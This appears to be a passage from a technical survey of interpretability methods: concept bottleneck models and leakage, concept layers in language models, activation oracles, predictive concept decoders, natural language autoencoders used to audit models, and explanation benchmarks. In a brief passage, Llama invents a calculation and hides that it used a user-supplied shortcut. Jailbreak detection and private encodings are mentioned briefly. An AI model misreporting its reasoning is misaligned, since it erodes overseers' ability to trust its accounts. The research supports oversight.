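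Correcting the concept sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, so the predictor receives one of the two vectors unmixed. Both vectors depend on the image and may have 16 entries, so they can also carry information about the species, which remains after a correction. Training also corrects a random quarter of the concepts at each step, which teaches the predictor to respond to corrections. These models are accurate and respond well to corrections, but a reader who sees only "red wing: 97%" doesn't know what else the vector contains.

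### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the standard training loss. The loss rewards each concept value for containing the concept and never penalises it for containing anything else. In principle, a value could encode the whole photograph. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty that, for yes-or-no concepts, amounts to

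$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present}\\ -3 & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_j$ is the encoder's output for concept $j$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls $z_j$ towards the same value for every bird with a red wing. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the predictor can make little use of a difference between 2.9 and 3.1.

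Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some properties off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the encoder's output removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. In one test, on the Shapes3D dataset, the task was to recognise an object's shape. The only concepts were the object's colour and size, and the omitted properties included the colours of the floor and walls.

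| Model | Shapes3D, leakage | Shapes3D, accuracy | CUB, leakage | CUB, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard CBM, concepts predicted in sequence | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

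The Shapes3D results are the clearest demonstration of leakage in this literature. The dataset has four shapes, and colour and size are unrelated to shape. A model without leakage should therefore predict shape from colour and size correctly about 25% of the time, but the standard model was always right.

The table also shows two weaknesses in the leakage measure. With the weak penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model recognised every shape. The measure covers only the omitted properties, so it missed leakage of the label itself. For the hard model, the figure overstates leakage. Almudévar and colleagues measured it before rounding, but the model's predictor receives only the rounded values, and its accuracy was close to guessing.

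On CUB, even the strong penalty lowered concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, it hardly reduced leakage, from 18.5% to 17.6%, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that varied photographs remain difficult. Correcting concepts worked better with the penalty. Correcting many concepts could increase a standard model's error, but corrections improved minimal models with a weak or medium penalty more than they improved hard models.

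Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a measure of task leakage directly into the training loss. For each concept $i$, they penalise

$$\frac{\big(I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)\big)^2}{H(Y)^2}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is normally hard to use in training because estimating it involves sorting values into bins, which gives no gradient. Moreau and colleagues instead place a smooth bump at each concept value and add up the bumps to estimate how the values are distributed, both overall and within each class. Squaring the difference also penalises a concept value that reveals less about the label than it should.

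They tested the loss on news articles with photographs, which the model sorted into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the values for "athletic performance" differed between food, music and technology articles, although the concept has little to do with any of them. By the end, the three distributions had almost merged. Adding the loss reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it.

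The evidence on birds is weaker. Moreau and colleagues used only 15 of the 200 species. Their model also takes text as input, and they generated each bird's description from its attribute labels, so the model could get many of the concepts from the text instead of recognising them in the image.

A penalty on one concept at a time can also miss information that concepts carry jointly. Suppose the model gives "red wing" and "thick bill" values of either 0.91 or 0.97, making the two values equal for cardinals and different for tanagers. Neither value alone gives any information about the species, but together they identify it. Moreau and colleagues' loss would be zero for this code. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty would discourage it, because that penalty applies to any departure from the target value.

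### The case for leaving some leakage in

An incomplete concept set lacks some of the information about the label that the photograph $X$ contains, so $I(Y;X\mid C) > 0$ and a model without leakage cannot reach full accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, because experts rarely know every relevant concept in advance and labelling is expensive. A model that excludes the missing information may be too inaccurate to use, so the practical aim should be to control leakage and keep it from interfering with corrections.

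Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part $\bar C_i$, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. $R$ is the set of all remainders, and the subscript $-i$ means "every concept except $i$".

1. Sufficiency: $I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$. The remainders hold all the information about the label that the concepts leave out.
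2. Localisation: $I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$. What concept $i$ adds about the label is in the part that a correction changes.

A bird model might have a number for "red wing" that a person can correct, and extra units for tail shape, which isn't on its list of concepts. Sufficiency requires the extra units to contain everything relevant that the list omits. Localisation requires the red wing to affect the model's output only through its own number. If the extra units also encoded the red wing, correcting the number would leave that second copy unchanged.

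Training directly for localisation is hard. For sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the ordinary penalty for wrong labels computed after replacing every concept with its true value. This trains the predictor to label inputs accurately from corrected concepts, while the extra units learn to supply the remaining information needed.

The main test used CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra units and the new loss identified 73.3% of species correctly. An independently trained model without extra units, which leaks very little, identified 47.6%. The two models recognised the 22 concepts about equally well, scoring 0.937 and 0.939 out of 1. The hybrid model also improved when simulated users corrected its concepts, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the other model with all its concepts corrected.

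Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used the concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both. The average overlap was 4.45 for two models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the new loss, the hybrid model's overlap was only 2.01.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They also show that common measures of interpretability, such as concept accuracy, cannot distinguish a leaky model from one that hardly leaks. The results are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. The hybrid model's 26-point advantage must come from the extra units, which have no names. Comparing the five largest weights is a weak test when there are 500 inputs, because small contributions can add up, as Discover-then-Name's results on ImageNet showed.

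Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining what makes a bird a cardinal with explaining why the model gave its answer. A model restricted to 22 concepts can't do the first, but its concept values do explain its answer, even a wrong one. The hybrid model's concept values explain only part of its answer, and the reader isn't told how large that part is.

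Another experiment in the paper shows that a successful correction reveals little about the original prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its units to the concepts, and trained it with the new loss but without any penalty for wrong concept values. Correcting those units improved the network's predictions, even though the uncorrected units recognised the concepts with a score of only 0.81.

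### When a true correction does harm

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper states that neither the two conditions nor any other property of the concept representations can guarantee that corrections will help, because the outcome also depends on how the predictor uses the representations. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, turned this caveat into a theorem in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

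They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting increase in the average loss:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

According to the theorem, this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision. The proof uses an example in which a known concept $C$ and a missing concept $U$ are each 0 or 1, and the quantity to predict is $Y = C + bU$, where $b$ is greater than 1. The encoder outputs $\hat C$, which is occasionally wrong. The extra unit $Z$ stores whether $\hat C$ and $U$ differ, so the predictor has to combine $Z$ with $\hat C$ to recover $U$.

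Let $b$ be 10, and take a case where both concepts are 1, so that the right answer is 11.

| | Concept value | Extra unit | Recovered $U$ | Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the correction | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Before the correction, the model's value for $C$ is wrong, but the predictor still recovers $U$ because $Z$ was computed from the same wrong value. Correcting $C$ leaves $Z$ unchanged, so the predictor now gets $U$ wrong, which makes the prediction error ten times as large. If the encoder errs 1% of the time, correcting every error raises the average squared loss from 0.01 to 1.

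This settles the logical question, but a constructed example can't show how often real models behave this way. The proof also uses a predictor suited to uncorrected values, whereas $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ trains the predictor on corrected ones. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested that loss on CUB. They made 80 lists of 50 attributes each and trained hybrid models with 32 extra units. They then corrected the 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders.

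The new loss worked as intended once all 50 concepts were correct. Without it, full correction raised the average test loss by 0.0198; with it, the test loss fell by 0.0019. But a person is unlikely to correct all 50, and the new loss does not constrain the stages in between. On 91.2% of the correction paths, the test loss at some intermediate stage was higher than with no corrections.

Verghese and colleagues added a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

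$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss for one photograph after correcting the concepts in $S$, and training picks $S$ and the next concept $i$ at random. This second loss can change only the predictor and the extra units, so training can't reduce it by making the concept predictions worse. The share of paths with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

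The 91.2% figure makes the problem look larger than it is, because a path counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any stage. The worst rise among the sampled paths averaged 0.0054, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct species from 70% to about 69.6%. The second loss reduced that rise to 0.0004. But these are averages over the whole test set, so they can hide large changes in both directions for individual birds.

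Harm increased as the concept lists became less complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga's argument for leakage is strongest when lists are incomplete. A complete list doesn't remove the risk, because correcting "mainly yellow" but not "yellow crown" can give the predictor a combination of values that never occurred in training. Correcting concepts in random order may also misrepresent practice, since a radiologist would choose which concepts to check. Verghese and colleagues leave such choices to future work.

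Neither paper shows that a leaky model's concept values explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga has a strong case for using a hybrid model when a doctor mainly wants accurate predictions that improve with expert help. Someone auditing why a patient received a grade has more reason to accept the less accurate model, or at least to ask how much of the score came from unnamed units.

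## Do these methods work inside language models?

A bird classifier makes one choice among 200 species, while a language model writing a paragraph makes hundreds of choices, each among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an explanation of one token explains very little of the answer. Some bird models can use a complete set of concepts, but the concepts that might matter to a language model range from "sarcasm" to "ranked-choice voting", and any list short enough to read will leave out most of what determines the next word.

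Researchers have either built a concept layer into the language model or trained a second model to describe the first one's activations in words.

### A concept layer for classifying text

Classification is the easier case because there is still a fixed label. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, started from RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. They adapted the label-free pipeline for images. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a model that turns sentences into vectors took CLIP's place in scoring them. Sun and colleagues also added a step that corrects the scores before the concept layer trains on them:

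$$s_i' = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i > 0 \text{ and concept } i \text{ belongs to the text's class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This step raised accuracy on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Without the correction | With the correction | Ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
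| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes the gap, but it uses the class label to set the concept targets. If a customer complains about the price in a positive review, the target for "overpriced" is zero because that concept is assigned to the negative class. The unit therefore learns something closer to "negative review that mentions the price". VLG-CBM had the same flaw in bird classification, where random words worked almost as well as real concepts.

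The final layer does depend on the units, whatever they detect. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about high prices. The unit was apparently responding to something else in many of the rest.

### Generating text with a few named units

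Sun and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to generate text. They placed a layer of named units next to a layer of unnamed ones, and a linear layer uses both to score every possible next token. The named units were the dataset's classes, so the news model had four: world, sport, business and technology. Four numbers can't determine whether the next word is "the" or "goalkeeper", so the unnamed units have to provide nearly all the information for that prediction.

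As in the hybrid bird models, the unnamed units could duplicate a concept and leave the "sport" unit with no influence. To prevent this, a linear classifier learns to predict the topic from the unnamed units during training, while those units learn to make its predictions uniform across topics. This removes only the topic information that a linear classifier can detect, so the units may still encode the topic nonlinearly.

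Sun and colleagues tested steering by setting one named unit to 100 and the others to zero, then generating text from an empty prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns the text a high probability.

| Dataset | Steering works | Without the adversarial classifier | Chance | Perplexity | Perplexity, ordinary model |
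| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 82% | 57% | 50% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 95% | 69% | 50% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 25% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 7% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The adversarial classifier clearly matters. Sun and colleagues describe the perplexity as similar to the ordinary model's, but on Yelp it doubled. A unit that steers a whole text towards sport is useful for control but explains very little about why the model chose any one word.

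### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried the same idea with far more concepts. Its model, announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026), has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model's hidden state splits into about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts that the model learned without labels, and a residual for the rest, according to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*.

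The known concepts needed labels on an enormous scale. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer sits just before the final linear layer, so the score (logit) for a token $y$ is a sum:

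$$\ell_y = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} \phi_c(y) + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{discovered}} \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is concept $c$'s contribution and $\rho(y)$ is the residual's. Suppose the logit for "goal" is 8, with 3 from known concepts, 4 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual. If "football" contributes 2, removing it lowers the logit to exactly 6. If the logit for "point" is 7 and doesn't depend on "football", "point" now has the higher logit.

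The split between concepts and residual differs for every token. Guide Labs found that concepts contributed a larger share of the prediction in larger models. In the example, seven eighths of the logit comes from concepts, but only three eighths of it comes from concepts whose meaning someone fixed before training. About three quarters of Steerling's concepts are discovered, and someone still has to work out what they represent. Contributions can also have opposite signs, so a small residual total may hide large effects that cancel.

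As with a SENN, the sum doesn't explain where its terms come from. The technical report acknowledges this and calls its notion of interpretability a "targeted guarantee" for particular questions about the output. It also acknowledges that a variable named "sports" could leak information about gender.

Steerling has an advantage in testing which input words mattered. It is a diffusion language model, trained by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with a mask gives it the kind of input it was trained on. This avoids the main problem that Hooker and colleagues found with deleting pixels. Steerling's links to training data are weaker evidence, because they retrieve passages that the model represents similarly, and the technical report does not present those passages as causes of the output.

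Steerling comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs isolated the effect of the concept layer by comparing matched models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The experiments support this finding for models up to about Steerling's size, and Guide Labs expects it to hold for much larger ones. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, suppressing and combining concepts during generation without retraining.

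### Training a model to describe features

The other approach does not change the language model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained "explainer" models to describe directions in the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer receives a direction as if it were a word and learns to describe what activates it. The training targets were existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the direction, the target might be "city names".

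To check a description $E$, another model reads it and predicts how strongly the direction should activate on each token $t$ of new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

$$\text{score}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\, \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

This tests whether the description fits what activates the direction, and leaves open what the direction does to the output.

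Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model describes itself better than other models do. They call this privileged access. A language model judged how well each description matched the reference description, and the correlation test covered whole activation vectors, which the explainers had not trained on. Both scores are out of 100:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference | Correlation, whole activations |
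| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The predecessor did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama did badly until Li and colleagues trained a map between the two activation spaces. Performance therefore seems to depend on how similar the activation spaces are, and a copy of the model is just the closest match available.

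Another of their tests does not need such a map. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained explainers to predict how Qwen's answers would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 58.1%, and an untrained Qwen 8.9%. This is better evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. But a copy of Qwen could succeed by answering the question itself, without access to the reasons for its answer.

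### Asking questions about activations

Li and colleagues' explainers answer a few fixed kinds of question. An activation oracle should answer any question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activations $v$ from one model into a copy of it by adding them to the copy's own activations at placeholder tokens, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

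The copy trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about the hidden instructions given to the original model, and in others, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text was positive. In the rest, it had to give the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

An oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested for information that the text didn't contain. In one test, twenty models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, they trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the open models,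 it got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

These results show that an oracle can recover some information beyond the text but misses most of it. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and do not learn to express uncertainty. The method does not check individual answers against the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training data and the word-prediction task, and proposes supplying activations from several layers and positions.

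A predictive concept decoder makes the answers easier to check by putting a concept bottleneck between the activations and the oracle. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder that keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token of Llama-3.1-8B's input:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The decoder receives $a'$ and a question but not the original activations, so its answers must depend on the active concepts. The encoder and decoder first train by predicting the next 16 tokens of web text, which requires no labels. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model infers about its user. An automatic pipeline writes a description of each concept.

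In one test, a user asked for a large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When Huang and colleagues asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder mentioned the shortcut much more often than Llama did. However, the decoder detected one way of tricking Llama into giving dangerous instructions more than three times as often without the bottleneck.

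The concepts can also make a doubtful answer look better supported than it is. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was active for 48 of the 50 requests. But its description also covers full stops and "references to future events", and requests for bomb instructions might activate a legal concept whatever caused the refusal. The evidence is stronger in a second case, where Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's answers mentioned dates about 30% of the time, date concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

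### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) builds a check into its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to rebuild the activation from the words $z$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

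AR is the model that rebuilds the activations, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect rebuilding. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A good rebuild shows that the words carry information about the activation, but not that they mean what a reader takes them to mean. The two models could develop a private code, as the selector and predictor did with punctuation. The pair starts from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty discourages it from producing unreadable text. A description that repeats the context word for word could also score well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the score compares each rebuild with only one activation, so a description can score well without ruling out other accounts.

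*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the initial descriptions affect the result of training. Training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% when the descriptions began as implausible guesses about the text, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% when they began as plausible ones. If this holds for large models, readable and sensible descriptions come more from the initial summaries than from the rebuilding objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the opposite trend in three Claude models, where descriptions became more informative during training.

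Their best evidence comes from editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. With strong enough steering, the new second line ended in "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time.

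Individual claims in the descriptions are often false, but themes that recur across them can still be useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the descriptions. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

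Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded descriptions for claims that a language model could verify and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training also made them vague, so the researchers did it only at the end. They also found that with longer training, descriptions became worse at revealing mathematical techniques and the period of a book, even though the rebuilt activations kept improving.

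*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help a predictor judge if editing a feature of a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the three activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools did help uncover what models had learned from narrow training, so they seem better at revealing what a model represents than why it acts as it does.

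Comparing two models is one such use. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts an original model's activations from those of a retrained copy and describes the difference in words. The method recovered most of the secret words from models that give hints about them, but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful training.

### Detecting and steering concepts

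Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested simpler methods in two ways on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts per layer, a method had to detect the concept in new text and steer the model to write about it. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

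| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small add-on) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
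| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The probe was almost the best detector but nearly useless for steering. The detection test is rather easy, though, since counting words, which uses no activations, scored 0.914.

The concepts in AxBench came from automatic labels for the autoencoder features, so a bad label lowers the feature's score. Using labelled examples to choose features fixed detection but did not improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and relabelled features with a different supervised procedure, which brought steering close to the level of LoRA, although LoRA was itself well behind prompting in AxBench. Their result suggests that the features can be useful for steering, but the procedure no longer finds and names them without supervision.

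### At the scale of current models

In AxBench, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect activation steering to catch up with prompting. Prompting still can't replace activation steering as a test of an explanation, because it doesn't show which direction the model uses.

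Researchers have used concept layers in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and for Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku oracle recovered 35% of the facts about fictional people. NLAs have gone furthest, since Anthropic has used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview before release, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Bazzani and Mossing.

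More capable models can also make a test of these tools obsolete. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it used NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it used the text, so the descriptions contained information it could not report directly. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text, which leaves less room for an NLA to improve the answers.

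## How are the explanations tested, and do they help people?

One way to test an explanation method is to try it on a network whose reasons researchers already know.

### Planting the answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, their method for scoring a concept's influence on a class, on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They trained four networks, each on a different version of the dataset. In one version, every caption named the class. In the others, random words such as "rabbit" replaced a different share of the captions, up to all of them.

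Such a network can learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions, reasoning that its accuracy would stay high only if it had learned to use the picture. They then computed one concept vector from the class's photographs and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score in each case. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions had higher accuracy without captions and higher TCAV scores for the picture. This is good evidence for TCAV, though it comes from only a few classes and networks. The known answer is also approximate, because a network that had learned both cues would stay accurate without captions even if captions strongly affected its output when present.

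Fifty online workers then tried to answer the same question from heat maps. Each worker looked at four photographs and their maps at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because its score summarises a whole class, while the workers saw only four photographs at a time.

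A model simple enough to read also provides a known answer against which to check an explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 scribes had copied part of a medieval Bible, using ten measurements of the writing. They used LIME to explain one of the tree's predictions. When they overwrote three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value, LIME began to count some evidence in the wrong direction. But LIME's score for how well it fitted the tree rose from 0.13 to 0.39, so a method's internal measure of fit can improve while its explanation gets worse.

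### Editing restaurant reviews

Planted captions are artificial, but Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of ordinary concepts in *CEBaB* by having people edit real text. They asked online workers to change one aspect of each of 2,299 restaurant reviews (the food, service, ambience or noise) and leave the rest alone. For example, a review that praised the lobster and criticised the waiter might be edited to criticise both. This produced 15,089 texts, each with star ratings from five workers.

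Let $N(x)$ be a classifier's probabilities for the possible star ratings of review $x$, and let $x'$ be the edited review. The concept's real effect on the output is $N(x') - N(x)$. If $E(x,c')$ is the effect that an explanation method predicts for changing the concept to $c'$, the method's error is the average distance between the two over all the pairs $D$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D} \text{Dist}\big(N(x')-N(x),\; E(x,c')\big)$$

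Suppose a classifier with two outputs, "good" and "bad", gives a review probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After an edit that describes the food as terrible, they become 0.3 and 0.7, so the real effect is $(-0.6, +0.6)$. A method that predicted $(-0.2, +0.2)$ would have the direction right but the size wrong. Abraham and colleagues therefore used three distances, which compare direction, size, and both together.

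Their very simple baseline looked for an unrelated review whose four aspects matched those of the edited one, and used the classifier's output for that review instead. None of the six published methods they tested, including TCAV, clearly beat it. Two matched the best result on at least one distance. These were INLP, which repeatedly removes a concept's direction from the activations, and S-Learner, which fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels.

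This is a poor result for the field, but the comparison was unfair to TCAV. Unlike TCAV, the baseline had the direction of the edit and an estimate of the other aspects. TCAV also measures the effect of a tiny step towards a concept, which may differ from the effect of replacing good food with bad.

The dataset also shows how a plausible explanation could be unfaithful. Changing the food from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and one classifier's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. An explanation that gave service the weight people give it would look sensible but understate its effect on this classifier.

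### Replacing the human editor

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to CEBaB with longer texts and more concepts. Its three datasets imitate medical forum posts, job applicants' personal statements, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. In each dataset, equations compute the values of at least eight concepts from one another and from random noise. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then uses these values, an invented author and a template to write a text of at least 300 words.

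To change a concept, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, author and template the same, recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They also test whether a method puts the effects of two changes in the right order, which suits methods whose scores have no natural scale. A method that ordered the effects at random would be right about half the time.

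| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On CEBaB, editing texts with a language model had worked better than finding similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because language models imitate human editors well, which helps only when human edits are the standard. A method's ranking can therefore depend on how the benchmark's creators produced the "true" effects.

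The winning method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the task, and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The method finds similar texts with a network much like DeBERTa, so it may do well partly because it resembles the model it is explaining.

LIBERTy also measures something different from CEBaB. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education described in the text, and a classifier that ignored gender completely would still show an effect of gender. This effect shows how the model's output would differ if the applicant's gender had been different from the start, but not whether the model uses gender.

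### Scrambling the network

If someone destroys what a network has learned, an explanation of the network should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to test heat maps in two ways. It compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network with random weights, and with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. The paper also shows that an edge detector, which has no access to the network, can produce pictures that look much like heat maps.

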